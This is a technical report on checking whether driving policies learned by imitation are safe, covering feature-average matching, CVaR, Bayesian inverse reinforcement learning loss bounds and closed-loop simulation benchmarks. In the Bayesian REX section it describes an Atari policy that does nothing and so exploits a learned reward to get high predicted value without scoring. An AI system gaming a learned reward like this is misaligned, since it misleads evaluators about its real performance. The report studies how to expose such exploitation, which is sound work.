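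The evaluator should group situations by things outside the driver's control, such as the type of road. If the groups depend on the car's own speed, a driver who speeds in town ends up in the motorway group. Comparing averages from every starting state can also miss a driver who swaps town and motorway speeds within one drive, if the car starts in town and then joins a motorway.

The main drawback of computing averages separately for each situation is that it takes much more data. By the earlier calculation, about 1,280 drives are enough to estimate 15 averages to within 5 percent of their range. With 20 situations there are 300 averages, and each situation needs about 1,880 drives, for a total of nearly 38,000. Using a few situations chosen for their danger is more practical than dividing all driving into many situations.

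### Bad trips behind a good average

Averaging over trips hides differences in the same way. For example, two drivers might each make 100 two-minute trips. One is in contact with another car for 7.2 seconds on every trip. The other is in contact for the whole of six trips and has no contact on the other 94. Both have the same average, 6 percent of the time in collision.

The mixtures that Abbeel and Ng use to match the expert can easily produce the second pattern. A mixture keeps the same policy for a whole drive, so its average may not describe any single drive. Suppose a careful expert spends 6 percent of each trip close behind another car because other drivers keep cutting in. A mixture can match this average by tailgating from start to finish on 6 percent of trips.

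The evaluator can detect this from the share of trips with at least one critical event and from the worst trips. A common measure of the worst trips is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which at the 90 percent level is the average over the worst tenth of trips. For the driver with 7.2 seconds of contact on every trip, the CVaR is 7.2 seconds. For the other driver, it is 72 seconds, because the worst ten trips include six with 120 seconds of contact and four with none.

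*RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) used CVaR to study generative adversarial imitation learning, which, like adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, trains a policy against a classifier. The five tasks used simulated robots and a known cost function. On two of them, the learned policy had more very costly runs than the expert, with 250 runs each. Its CVaR was also much higher than the expert's on most of the tasks. Adding CVaR to the training objective reduced this risk.

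Imperfect imitation may explain some of those bad runs. But *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) argues that ordinary imitation can't ensure that a policy does as well as the expert on a goal that includes CVaR. The mixture example shows why, since even a perfect match in averages doesn't determine how bad the worst trips are.

Without a known reward function, an evaluator can calculate CVaR for one measure at a time, such as seconds of tailgating per drive. The estimate for the expert will be rough because the worst tenth of 40 drives is only four.

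### Features missing from the list

All of these replies require the evaluator to think of the danger in advance. To see how much a missing feature can matter, write the true reward as a weighted sum plus an error:

R(s) = w·φ(s) + e(s)

where the absolute value of e(s) is never more than e_max. The difference in value between the two drivers then has three parts:

V_L − V_E = w·(μ_L − μ_E) + E_L[Σ γ^t e(s_t)] − E_E[Σ γ^t e(s_t)]

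where E_L and E_E are averages over the learned driver's and the expert's drives. The first part is at most ε, as before. Each of the other two is at most e_max · (1 + γ + γ² + …), or e_max/(1−γ). Therefore:

|V_L − V_E| ≤ ε + 2e_max/(1−γ)

Syed and Schapire include the same term, 2e_max/(1−γ), in the guarantee for their own algorithm. Suppose passing a cyclist too closely should carry a penalty of 0.1 per step, and no feature records it. With γ = 0.99, the extra term is 2 × 0.1/0.01 = 20, compared with an ε of about 2.06 in the earlier example of a close match.

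We can tighten this worst-case bound here because the error is always between −0.1 and 0. The omitted penalty can therefore change the gap by at most 10, and only if one driver always passes cyclists too closely and the other never does. If the learned driver did so 5 percent of the time and the expert never did, the loss would be about 0.5. Matching the listed features more closely or collecting more demonstrations wouldn't reduce this loss.

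Abbeel and Ng note that having a separate feature for every state and action would make it possible to represent any reward. But the expert's averages would then be very hard to estimate. Even one feature per cell in their 128 by 128 gridworld would mean 16,384 features, and estimating the averages to the precision used earlier would take about 176 million demonstrations under their formula.

An evaluator can't detect a missing feature from the averages of the features already listed, so they have to calculate measures not used in training, such as the gap when passing cyclists, and compare the drivers on those. It also helps to watch the roll-outs, which is how Levine and colleagues caught a learned driver speeding in the right lane.

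### Faults copied from the expert

Even if the features are complete and the match is perfect, the expert may drive badly. The 2004 guarantee is two-sided, so the learned driver will then do "almost as badly", as Syed and Schapire put it. The designer often already knows whether more of a feature is good or bad, and Syed and Schapire propose using that knowledge.

With every feature coded so that more is better, they restrict the weights to non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Learning becomes a game between two players. One chooses a policy, which can be a mixture, and the other chooses weights that make the policy look as bad as possible compared with the expert:

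v* = max over policies, min over weights, of (w·μ_L − w·μ_E)

With weights like these, the value in brackets is a weighted average of the differences between the two drivers. Its minimum is the smallest difference, so the best policy maximizes its smallest improvement over the expert.

The result v* can't be negative, because for any fixed weights some policy does at least as well as the expert, and by von Neumann's minimax theorem the value of the game is the same whichever player chooses first. If v* is above zero, the policy beats the expert under every permitted reward.

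To find this policy, the algorithm starts with equal weights on the features and finds the best policy for those weights. It then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy compares worst with the expert, and repeats. The final driver is an equal mixture of all the policies found, so its averages can also hide bad trips. The number of rounds grows with ln k, where k is the number of features, compared with k ln k for the projection algorithm.

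Syed and Schapire tested both algorithms in their three-feature driving simulator. The fast expert drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions, while the bad expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection algorithm | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game algorithm | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
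| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection algorithm | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game algorithm | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game algorithm without an expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection algorithm matched both experts' averages to the precision shown. Comparing the averages would reveal nothing wrong, so the evaluator should apply the same safety limits to the expert's own drives before using them as a standard.

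The game algorithm did better, but after learning from the fast expert it still hit 0.5 cars per second. That expert drove at the highest possible speed and never left the road, so no policy could improve on all three features, and v* was zero. A policy with 1.1 collisions per second would also have met the guarantee.

The bad expert left room for improvement on every feature. If the simulator ran at ten steps a second, like Abbeel and Ng's, avoiding all contact would raise the average of the collision feature by about 0.11. Staying on the road would raise the average of the road feature by 0.40, and driving at medium speed would raise that of the speed feature by 0.25. The collision feature had the least room for improvement, so the worst-case weights would fall on it, and the best policy would never hit anything.

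The last row shows how much the designer's coding of the features contributes. Without an expert, the algorithm maximises the smallest feature average. The slowest speed scores 1/2, the same as never touching another car, so speed can never be the only feature with the lowest average. The worst-case weights therefore go to collisions or leaving the road whenever either occurs, and the algorithm learned to avoid both without any demonstrations.

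This remedy depends on knowing each feature's sign, meaning whether more of it is better or worse. Higher speed is better in some traffic and worse in other traffic. If the designer includes both speed and its negative as features, any improvement in one is a loss in the other, so the smallest improvement across all features can't be above zero. A single feature with an uncertain sign therefore removes the guarantee of beating a bad expert.

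## Bounding the loss when the reward is unknown

The checks so far either compare feature averages without considering how much each feature matters, or rely on one recovered set of weights. An evaluator can instead consider many rewards that the expert might have, calculate how much the learned driver would lose under each, and report a limit that the loss is unlikely to exceed.

### The worst case over all rewards

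If any weights are possible, the evaluator has to find the ones that make the learned driver look worst compared with the expert. These put all the weight on the feature where the two drivers differ most, so the greatest possible loss is the largest single feature difference. Brown and Niekum call this the worst-case feature count bound.

The bound limits the loss compared with the best possible policy only if the expert drives optimally. It also requires the expert's true feature averages, so estimating them from a few drives can make the bound too low.

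The bound is also often pessimistic. For the learned nice driver in the 2004 highway table, the largest difference in feature expectations is 0.042, because the expert spent more time in the left lane than the learned driver did. The loss is that large only if the expert cares about nothing except being in the left lane. But this expert spent 60 percent of the time in the right lane and 13 percent in the left, which makes such a reward hard to believe.

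### Learning from the expert's choices

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir (2007) introduced in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives each reward a probability instead of picking one. It needs a model of how the expert chooses actions. Let Q_w(s,a) be the discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then driving as well as possible, with weights w. The usual model is

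P(a | s, w) = exp(c·Q_w(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(c·Q_w(s,b))

The number c describes how reliably the expert picks the best action. At c = 0 the expert chooses at random, and as c grows the expert becomes almost certain to pick the best action. An expert who follows this rule is called Boltzmann-rational.

Suppose a car comes up behind a slower one and the expert changes lanes. Under a cautious reward, changing lanes is worth 0.3 more than staying, while under a hasty reward, staying is worth 0.1 more. With c = 10, the probability of changing lanes is 0.95 under the cautious reward and 0.27 under the hasty one. If the two rewards were equally likely beforehand, the probability of the cautious one is now 0.95/(0.95 + 0.27), or 78 percent. After three such lane changes, it is 98 percent.

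This uses information that is lost in the averages. A careful expert averages zero collisions whether the road was empty or the expert steered around 50 cars, but only the second case makes it likely that the expert wants to avoid collisions.

With real features there are infinitely many possible weights, so the computer draws a sample of them by Markov chain Monte Carlo:

1. Start with any weights whose absolute values sum to 1.
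2. Shift a little weight between features to get a new candidate.
3. Solve the driving task for the candidate to find its Q values, and multiply the probabilities of all the expert's actions. Multiply the result by the candidate's prior probability, meaning its probability before any demonstrations.
4. Move to the candidate if this product is higher than for the current weights. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
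5. Repeat thousands of times, recording the current weights at regular intervals.

In the long run, the recorded weights follow the posterior distribution, which is the probability of each reward given the demonstrations.

### From sampled rewards to a limit

For each sampled w, Brown and Niekum calculate the learned policy's expected value difference, V*_w − w·μ_L, where V*_w is the value of the best policy for those weights. They sort these losses and find a high quantile, such as the level that the loss stays below for 95 percent of plausible rewards. In finance, this is called the value at risk.

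Because the samples are random, the 950th smallest of 1,000 losses may be below the true 95 percent quantile. Each sampled loss has a 0.95 chance of being below it, so the number that are below follows a binomial distribution with mean Nα and variance Nα(1−α), where N is the number of samples and α is 0.95. For 95 percent confidence, a normal approximation gives the position in the sorted list:

k = Nα + 1.645·√(Nα(1−α)) − 1/2, rounded up

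= 950 + 1.645 × 6.89 − 0.5 = 960.8, rounded up to 961

The limit is the 961st smallest loss. The confidence is about 94 percent for the 961st loss and just above 95 percent for the 962nd, by an exact binomial count. This confidence covers only the error from drawing a finite number of rewards. Drawing more rewards makes the quantile more precise, but we can learn more about the expert only from more demonstrations.

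Drivers B and C from the start of this report show how the limit behaves. B never hits anyone but leaves the right lane half the time, and C keeps right but touches another car one step in 100. Suppose all 1,000 sampled rewards have one of the two sets of weights used there.

| Driver | Loss with w = (0.2, −0.8) | Loss with w = (0.01, −0.99) | 961st loss if 30 samples have the first weights | 961st loss if 50 do |
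|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

B looks safer if the first weights have a probability of 3 percent, but C looks safer if they have a probability of 5 percent. A quantile can jump like this because it doesn't depend on how large the losses beyond it are, so the evaluator should also plot the whole sorted list.

### Results on gridworlds and the highway

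Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 random 9-by-9 gridworlds, with eight features and a discount factor of 0.9. They drew the true weights at random, generated optimal 100-step demonstrations, and learned policies with Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm. Because they knew the true weights, they could check how often each limit was at least as large as the true loss.

| Limit | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | How often it held |
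|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% quantile | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 99% quantile | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire's bound | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

The paper's table presents these figures as bounds, but the text describes those for the new method as average errors, meaning how far the bound exceeds the true loss.

The older bound rules out no possible loss here. Exactly one feature is active in each cell, so the rewards of two cells can differ by at most 1, and with a discount factor of 0.9 no policy can lose more than 10. Brown and Niekum say that the older theory would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94, but their formula gives about 12,000. For one demonstration, it gives 101.9 instead of the printed 142.59. We can reproduce both printed figures by using a discount factor of 0.95 and a 95 percent chance of failure instead of the stated 0.9 and 5 percent.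 The correction doesn't affect the conclusion, because 101.9 is also far above 10.

The new quantile limit is tighter than Syed and Schapire's bound partly because it assumes more. Their bound covers every permitted reward and makes no assumption about how the expert chooses actions. The worst-case feature count bound comes closer, but the quantile limit was still often four times tighter.

An evaluator also needs a limit on the loss that works for bad policies. Brown and Niekum tested this by changing the optimal policy's action in up to 64 of the 81 cells. With nine demonstrations, the limits held in more than 95 percent of the worlds. With only one demonstration, the limits held less often as the policies got worse, except for the limit on the 99 percent quantile.

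On the simulated highway, comparing averages had ranked the only collision-free policy last. The bounds on the loss put the policies in the correct order: 0.85 for the collision-free policy, 1.09 for the one that ignored other cars and 2.44 for the one that tried to hit them. The demonstrator changed lanes at random but always avoided other cars, so the likely rewards depend more on collisions than on lanes.

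But the first two limits are close together, even though the second policy averaged 13.65 collisions. An evaluator who accepted any loss up to 1.1 would pass both policies. The figures are averages over 20 repetitions, so a single demonstration could produce a different order.

### If the expert doesn't choose as assumed

The limit depends heavily on c. In another gridworld test, the demonstrator took a random action 20 percent of the time. When c was above 1 and no more than 10, the limits nearly always held and were tighter than the worst-case bound. At c = 50, they often fell below the true loss. Earlier researchers had used values from 25 to 500 for expert demonstrations.

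The example with the slower car shows why. Suppose the expert changes lanes twice and then, through inattention, stays behind the third car. The cautious reward still has a probability of 45 percent with c = 10, but less than 1 percent with c = 50, because such a lapse is then almost impossible for a cautious driver under the model. Brown and Niekum also delete repeated state-action pairs, so one lapse in a state counts as much as nine correct choices there.

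On a real road, nobody can check which value of c gives limits that hold. The evaluator can repeat the calculation for several values and report the largest limit, but this doesn't help if the expert's errors follow a different pattern from the one the model assumes. If a driver tailgates because they underestimate braking distances, the model infers that they don't mind the risk. More recordings of the same driver would increase the probability it assigns to the wrong reward.

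Researchers disagree about how much a wrong model of human behavior distorts the inferred reward. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases, including in a car environment. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality damaged the inferred rewards far more than the differences between the biases did. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) identifies mild assumptions under which the error in the reward weights grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that even a very mild error in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. The 2022 bound applies only if real drivers satisfy its assumptions, so an evaluator can't take it for granted.

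*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, when the model is correct, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations halve the error. But its error measure gives little importance to weights that barely affect the demonstrated behaviour, so the collision weight can stay badly wrong if the expert never comes near a collision.

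### What the prior decides

Brown and Niekum use a uniform prior, which treats all weight vectors whose absolute values sum to 1 as equally likely. This prior gives very little probability to rewards dominated by the collision weight. With k features, the probability that a particular weight exceeds t in absolute value is (1−t)^(k−1). Their driving reward has six features, so the probability that the collision weight exceeds 0.9 in absolute value is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, and half of those rewards favour collisions.

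The demonstrations may not correct this. In the earlier example with c = 10, the expert changes lanes with probability 0.998 if changing is worth 0.6 more than staying, and with probability almost exactly 1 if it is worth 1.2 more. So seeing the expert change lanes hardly helps to distinguish a strong dislike of collisions from an overwhelming one, and which one we infer depends mostly on the prior.

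This probably affected the driving limits. If the collision figures are counts per 100 steps, the policy that tries to hit cars would lose about 4.3 under a reward that depended only on avoiding collisions. Its limit was 2.44, so this reward must be among the 5 percent that the limit excludes. An evaluator who thinks collisions should dominate the reward has to choose a prior that reflects this, for example by allowing only negative collision weights and making large ones more likely.

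The prior matters most when the recordings contain little information. In a highway test with two cars, *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) inferred the rear car's target speed. The posterior was sharp and correct when the front car's target speed was higher than the rear car's, but it stayed broad and close to the prior when the front car blocked the rear one. A single best estimate would not show this difference.

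No prior can make up for a feature missing from the reward, such as tailgating in Brown and Niekum's driving reward, because every sampled reward uses the same list of features. The method also has no check on whether the demonstrator's aims are good. If the demonstrator had tried to hit cars, the policy that tries to hit cars would have received a low limit on its loss.

### Avoiding the repeated planning

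In step 3 of the sampling, the computer has to solve the whole driving task for every candidate reward. This is quick on a small grid. For Atari video games, Brown, Coleman and colleagues estimated that one sample would take more than ten hours of training on a graphics card, so 1,000 samples would take over a year. Their paper, *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), introduces Bayesian reward extrapolation, or Bayesian REX, which replaces the expert's actions with rankings. If a person prefers drive j to drive i, the likelihood is

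P(j preferred to i | w) = exp(β w·Φ_j) / (exp(β w·Φ_i) + exp(β w·Φ_j))

where Φ is a drive's total for each feature and β describes how reliable the rankings are. The computer calculates the totals once, and no planning is needed. It drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop.

The policy's value under each sampled reward is then w·μ_L, so its feature expectations μ_L need to be measured only once. But without planning, the value of the best policy is unknown. Bayesian REX therefore gives a lower limit on the policy's own value, in arbitrary units, instead of an upper limit on its loss. That lower limit is useful mainly for comparing policies.

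The researchers tested whether bounding the loss could expose policies that exploit the learned reward. In the games Beam Rider and Breakout, they included a policy that does nothing and so keeps the game going for a very long time without scoring.

| Game | Policy | Average predicted value | 5% quantile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Best of four partly trained policies | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
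| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | Weakest of four partly trained policies | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Breakout | Does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout | Policy trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |

In Beam Rider, the average prediction ranked the idle policy first, but the low quantile showed that it was a poor policy. In Breakout, the quantile ranked the idle policy above one that scored points and ranked the best policy last. None of the demonstrations had scored more than 32, so the sampled rewards gave widely different predictions for a policy that did much better. After the researchers added one ranked game from each of the last two policies, the quantile for the idle policy fell to −13.5 and the quantile for the best policy rose to 289.1. A low quantile can therefore mean that a policy is merely unfamiliar, and ranking a few of its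 drives can show whether it is actually bad.

They also ranked four ways of playing Enduro, a car-racing game. The quantiles were −113 for playing well, −130 for alternately passing cars and being passed, −161 for staying beside the last car, and −214 for ramming other cars. The game gives both of the last two a score of zero. With rankings, an evaluator can include simulated crashes, which careful experts never demonstrate. But with more than five unranked optimal demonstrations, the original Bayesian method did much better in gridworlds.

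Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues avoid the planning differently in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They estimate a distribution over Q values and work backwards to the reward, using the fact that

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[ max_b Q(s′,b) ]

where s′ is the next state. This takes one step, whereas going from a reward to its Q values requires solving the task. They tested it on tasks including the Highway Environment, a driving simulator, and on two Atari games. It is the first Bayesian method of this kind to learn from raw images. However, it approximates the posterior with normal distributions, which may misjudge the extremes that a high quantile depends on. The researchers also recommend adding data from situations the expert never visits, because the method learns its uncertainty only where it has data.

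### A driving test made of comparisons

An evaluator can also use preferences to test a finished policy. In *Value Alignment Verification* (2020), Brown, Schneider and colleagues design a "driver's test" in which the evaluator checks which of two drives the policy's reward favours. If people prefer drive A to drive B, acceptable weights must satisfy w·(Φ_A − Φ_B) > 0. Each preference rules out some weights, and the evaluator can drop any comparison whose result follows from the others.

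The nice driver's printed weights would produce the wrong ranking on one such question because, as we saw earlier, they give two minutes in the right lane with 37 seconds of contact a higher score than two minutes in the middle lane with none.

In a driving simulator with computer-generated preferences, the best tests classified every reward correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. A pilot test based on real people's preferences was right 72 percent of the time. The theory assumes that the driver acts optimally for a reward built from the same features as the human's reward. A policy that only outputs steering commands can't compare drives, and checking its actions can never prove exact agreement.

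### Deciding when there are enough demonstrations

A loss of 1.09 is hard to interpret. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the loss by the gap between the best policy and a random one:

normalised loss = (V* − V_L) / (V* − V_random)

The loss is scaled so that the best policy scores 0 and a random one scores 1. The robot keeps asking for demonstrations until the upper bound on the 95th percentile of this loss falls below a chosen threshold. On gridworlds and a simple driving task, its decisions to stop were almost always right, and it needed at least 25 percent fewer demonstrations than a rule that stopped only when the policy matched held-out demonstrations. When deliberately poor demonstrations were mixed in, it stopped too early less than 5 percent of the time, as long as they made up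 less than about 20 percent of the total.

Eleven people then taught the robot. In the driving task, 8 percent of their demonstrations were suboptimal for the reward they were supposed to follow. The method needed demonstrations in 25 percent of the states, compared with 60 and 69 percent for two simpler stopping rules. The participants rated its policies slightly higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

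The thresholds in these tests ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, which is far too lenient for a real car. Suppose only collisions matter, the best policy has none, and a random driver is in contact with other cars 20 percent of the time. Even a normalised loss of 0.05 would then allow contact 1 percent of the time, or 36 seconds an hour.

Trinh and colleagues also propose measuring the improvement over an existing policy as a fraction of that policy's value. This would suit a company replacing a policy it already trusts, but the fraction has the wrong sign if the old value is negative. For example, an improvement from −10 to −5 comes out as −50 percent. Policy values can easily be negative when the driving reward is mostly penalties, so the evaluator should use the plain difference instead.

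If the limit is too high, we have to choose which demonstration to request. Choosing the state with the highest limit on the loss reduced the number of states needed by about 13 percent. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the loss from a starting state may come from a decision much later in the drive, where a demonstration would be more informative. Their method picks the starting state from which a full demonstration should reveal most about where the policy makes mistakes. It has a guarantee, but only for finite sets of states and actions and a known c. For a car, a request could mean asking the expert to drive for a while in a simulator from a chosen scene.

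Another option is to change the policy. Brown and Niekum changed one action at a time in a small gridworld, each time choosing the change that most reduced the 99 percent quantile. The demonstration had shown that red cells were worse than white ones but not by how much, and the final policy avoided the red cells. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) balances the average value over the sampled rewards against the conditional value at risk, which here is the average value over the worst of those rewards. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends this method to continuous tasks in which the effects of actions are unknown. An evaluator of such a policy should draw new rewards before calculating a limit, because training fitted the policy to the first sample.

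Recent driving research mostly uses these posteriors for other purposes. *SocialTraj* (2025), for example, infers a distribution over how each surrounding driver weighs their own interests against others', and uses it to predict where each car will go.

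## Comparing distributions and crashes in closed-loop simulation

The limits on the loss depend on a list of features and on a model of how the expert chooses. Evaluators can do without the model of the expert if they run the policy in a simulator and record how often each speed or headway occurs, not just the averages, and how often the car crashes.

### Why the policy has to drive

In closed-loop simulation, unlike in an open-loop test, the policy's choices affect the situations it faces next, so a small error can take the car somewhere the expert never went. The policy has no recordings to copy there, so its next error is likely to be larger.

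Suppose a policy drifts out of its lane with probability 0.001 at each step, and never finds its way back because no expert ever demonstrated how. In an open-loop test, it agrees with the expert 99.9 percent of the time. In closed-loop simulation, the chance that it has left the lane by step t is 1 − 0.999^t. Adding these chances over a drive of T steps gives the expected number of steps outside the lane:

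Σ (1 − 0.999^t) ≈ 0.001 · T²/2, if the drive is short

In a ten-second drive of 100 steps, the policy spends about 5 steps outside its lane. In a two-minute drive of 1,200 steps, it spends about 502 steps outside its lane by the exact sum, or 42 percent of the drive. That is about 100 times as long outside the lane in a drive 12 times as long.

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) shows that this growth comes from the kind of comparison rather than from a weakness in one algorithm. If a learner matches the expert only on the expert's recorded states, with an error of ε per step, its loss over T steps can grow in proportion to εT². If it matches the expert on its own roll-outs, the loss grows at most in proportion to εT. The paper gives examples that reach both rates. If the learner can ask the expert what they would do in the states it reaches, the loss is at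 most proportional to εHT, where H is roughly the number of steps the expert needs to recover from a mistake. For a driver who can correct any drift within two seconds, H is about 20 at ten steps per second.

### What a histogram adds to an average

Suppose an expert keeps a headway of 1.5 seconds half the time and 2.5 seconds the other half. One learner sometimes tailgates, and another is more cautious than the expert:

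| | Expert | Tailgater | Cautious learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at 0.5 s | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Time at 1.5 s | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Time at 2.5 s | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| Average headway | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.1 s |
| Total variation from expert | – | 0.10 | 0.10 |

By average headway, the tailgater is a perfect match and the cautious learner isn't. The histogram shows that only the tailgater has dangerous gaps. Total variation, the simplest distance between two histograms, is half the sum of the absolute differences. For the tailgater:

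½ (|0.05 − 0| + |0.40 − 0.50| + |0.55 − 0.50|) = 0.10

By this distance, the tailgater differs from the expert, but the cautious learner differs by the same amount. The Wasserstein distance is also the same for both, at 0.10 seconds. It multiplies each share of time by how far that share has to move to turn one histogram into the other.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence separates the two learners, at least in one direction. It is the sum of p_L · log(p_L/p_E) over the bins, where p_L and p_E are the learner's and the expert's shares. It is 0.02 for the cautious learner and infinite for the tailgater, because the expert never has a headway of 0.5 seconds. If the learner and the expert are swapped in the formula, the values are only 0.02 and 0.06. The divergence can also be infinite because of a harmless headway that the expert's few drives happened not to include. Evaluators therefore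 often add a small amount to empty bins, but the result then depends on that amount.

Wide bins can also hide dangerous gaps. With one bin for headways below 2 seconds and one for those above, the tailgater's shares are 45 and 55 percent. The total variation falls to 0.05, and the dangerous gaps share a bin with the ordinary ones. An evaluator should therefore publish the histogram along with the total variation, using narrow bins where the gaps are short. Separate histograms of speed and gap can still miss dangerous combinations of the two, just as separate averages can.

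### The largest difference over a class of functions

Feature distances and histogram distances are versions of one formula. We choose a class F of functions of the state, and find the function whose average differs most between the two drivers:

D = max over f in F of ( E_L[f] − E_E[f] )

The choice of class determines the distance:

| Functions in the class | Resulting distance |
|---|---|
| Weighted sums of listed features, with absolute weights that sum to at most 1 | Largest single feature difference |
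| Weighted sums of listed features, with a weight vector no longer than 1 | Euclidean feature distance |
| All functions with values between 0 and 1 | Total variation |
| All functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance | Wasserstein distance |

The tailgater's difference of 0.10 from the expert comes from a function that equals 1 at headways of 0.5 and 2.5 seconds and 0 at 1.5 seconds. The function averages 0.60 for the tailgater and 0.50 for the expert.

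Swamy and colleagues point out that if the class contains the expert's true reward, a learner that matches the expert on every function in the class must earn the same reward. This is the 2004 guarantee without the fixed list of features. A larger class is more likely to contain the true reward, but it needs more data, because with few drives some function will always differ between the two drivers by chance.

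A short list of features can leave out part of the true reward, while a separate feature for every state-action pair needs far too many demonstrations. In *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020) add that a limited set of recordings contains only some of the possible pairs, and a policy judged with a feature for every pair would have to avoid all the others.

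Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy against a classifier, takes a middle course. The classifier D is a neural network that estimates the probability that a state and action came from the learned policy:

min over policies, max over D, of E_L[log D] + E_E[log(1 − D)]

GAIL's objective isn't exactly a difference of averages because it contains logarithms, but Swamy and colleagues treat GAIL as solving the same game or a closely related one. Some later versions drop the logarithms and fit the general formula directly.

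An evaluator can also use a classifier as a test. The classifier has to be new, and trained and tested on drives that the policy's training didn't use, because the policy has already learned to fool the old one. With equal numbers of samples from each driver, the best possible accuracy is ½ + ½ × total variation. For the tailgater that is 55 percent, even though every half-second gap identifies the tailgater. Accuracy close to 50 percent therefore doesn't rule out rare dangers. If the only difference were contact with other cars in 0.01 percent of steps, the best classifier would beat guessing by 0.005 percentage points.

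### Highway tests from 2017 to 2020

Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017), in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, tested GAIL on NGSIM, a public set of recordings with 45 minutes of traffic from each of two Californian highways. They took 1,000 ten-second scenes, replaced one car in each with the policy, and simulated each scene 20 times, for a total of about 56 hours of driving. The other cars followed their recorded paths but could brake to avoid hitting the policy's car from behind. The researchers measured:

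- the error in position, speed and place in the lane, up to five seconds ahead;
- the KL divergence from human driving for speed, acceleration, turn rate, jerk and inverse time to collision, with 100 bins each;
- the share of runs with a collision;
- the time spent more than a metre outside the road's outer marker;
- how often the car braked harder than 3 metres per second squared;
- the number of lane changes per run.

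A policy trained to copy actions predicted the human's path best for about the first two seconds, but its errors then accumulated. GAIL policies stayed on the road much longer and collided less often, and their lane-change rate was closer to the human rate than any other tested method's. The GAIL version with a memory of past observations matched human speed and acceleration well, but not turn rate or jerk. On straight roads it kept alternating between small left and right turns, which leaves the average turn rate near zero.

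The simplest baseline shows why evaluators need crash rates as well as histograms. It drew every action from the same Gaussian distribution, regardless of traffic. Its KL divergences were very low for everything except jerk, and it never braked hard, but it drove straight ahead and often hit other cars.

The collision rates also need a baseline, because GAIL may not have caused all of its collisions. A rule-based controller that shouldn't collide at all did so about as often as the GAIL policy with memory, probably because the recorded cars couldn't fully react to it. Running a careful controller in the same simulator gives a rough estimate of how many collisions the surrounding traffic causes.

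Kuefler and colleagues tested the policies in the environment where they had trained the GAIL policies. In *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior*, Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019) instead trained their policy on the first 15 minutes of data from one highway and tested it on the following 30. The policy drove 100 cars at once for 20 seconds, so these cars reacted to each other.

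They also added penalties to adversarial imitation, with a full penalty for colliding or leaving the road and half that for hard braking. All three events became rarer than without the penalties. This is weak evidence of better driving in general, because training penalised these events directly. Lane changes, time gaps and speeds also moved closer to the human figures, which is stronger evidence because no penalty applied to them.

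Two results in the 2020 article concern the design of such tests. A policy trained to drive one car among recorded ones got worse rapidly as it took over more of the cars in the scene, so a good result for a single car doesn't show that the policy can drive many at once. On an oval track with four driving styles, from passive to aggressive, ordinary GAIL reproduced the differences between styles for about ten seconds, then drifted towards an average driver, which a ten-second test would have missed.

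### How the Waymo challenge scores realism

The best-known current benchmark of this kind is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, run by the self-driving company Waymo. Entrants receive about one second of recorded traffic and simulate the next eight seconds 32 times, for every car, cyclist and pedestrian in the scene. Waymo's *Sim Agents* page gives the current measures:

- motion: speed, acceleration, and the angular version of each;
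- interaction: distance to the nearest object, collisions, and time to collision;
- map: distance to the road edge, leaving the road, and running a red light.

For a measure such as speed, the score for one car takes four steps:

1. Collect the car's speed at all 80 steps of all 32 simulations, which gives 2,560 values.
2. Sort them into bins and calculate the share in each bin.
3. For each step of the real recording, look up the share of the bin that contains the real speed.
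4. Take the geometric mean of these 80 shares.

In symbols, with p̂ for the simulated share:

likelihood = exp( (1/80) Σ log p̂(bin of the real value at step t) )

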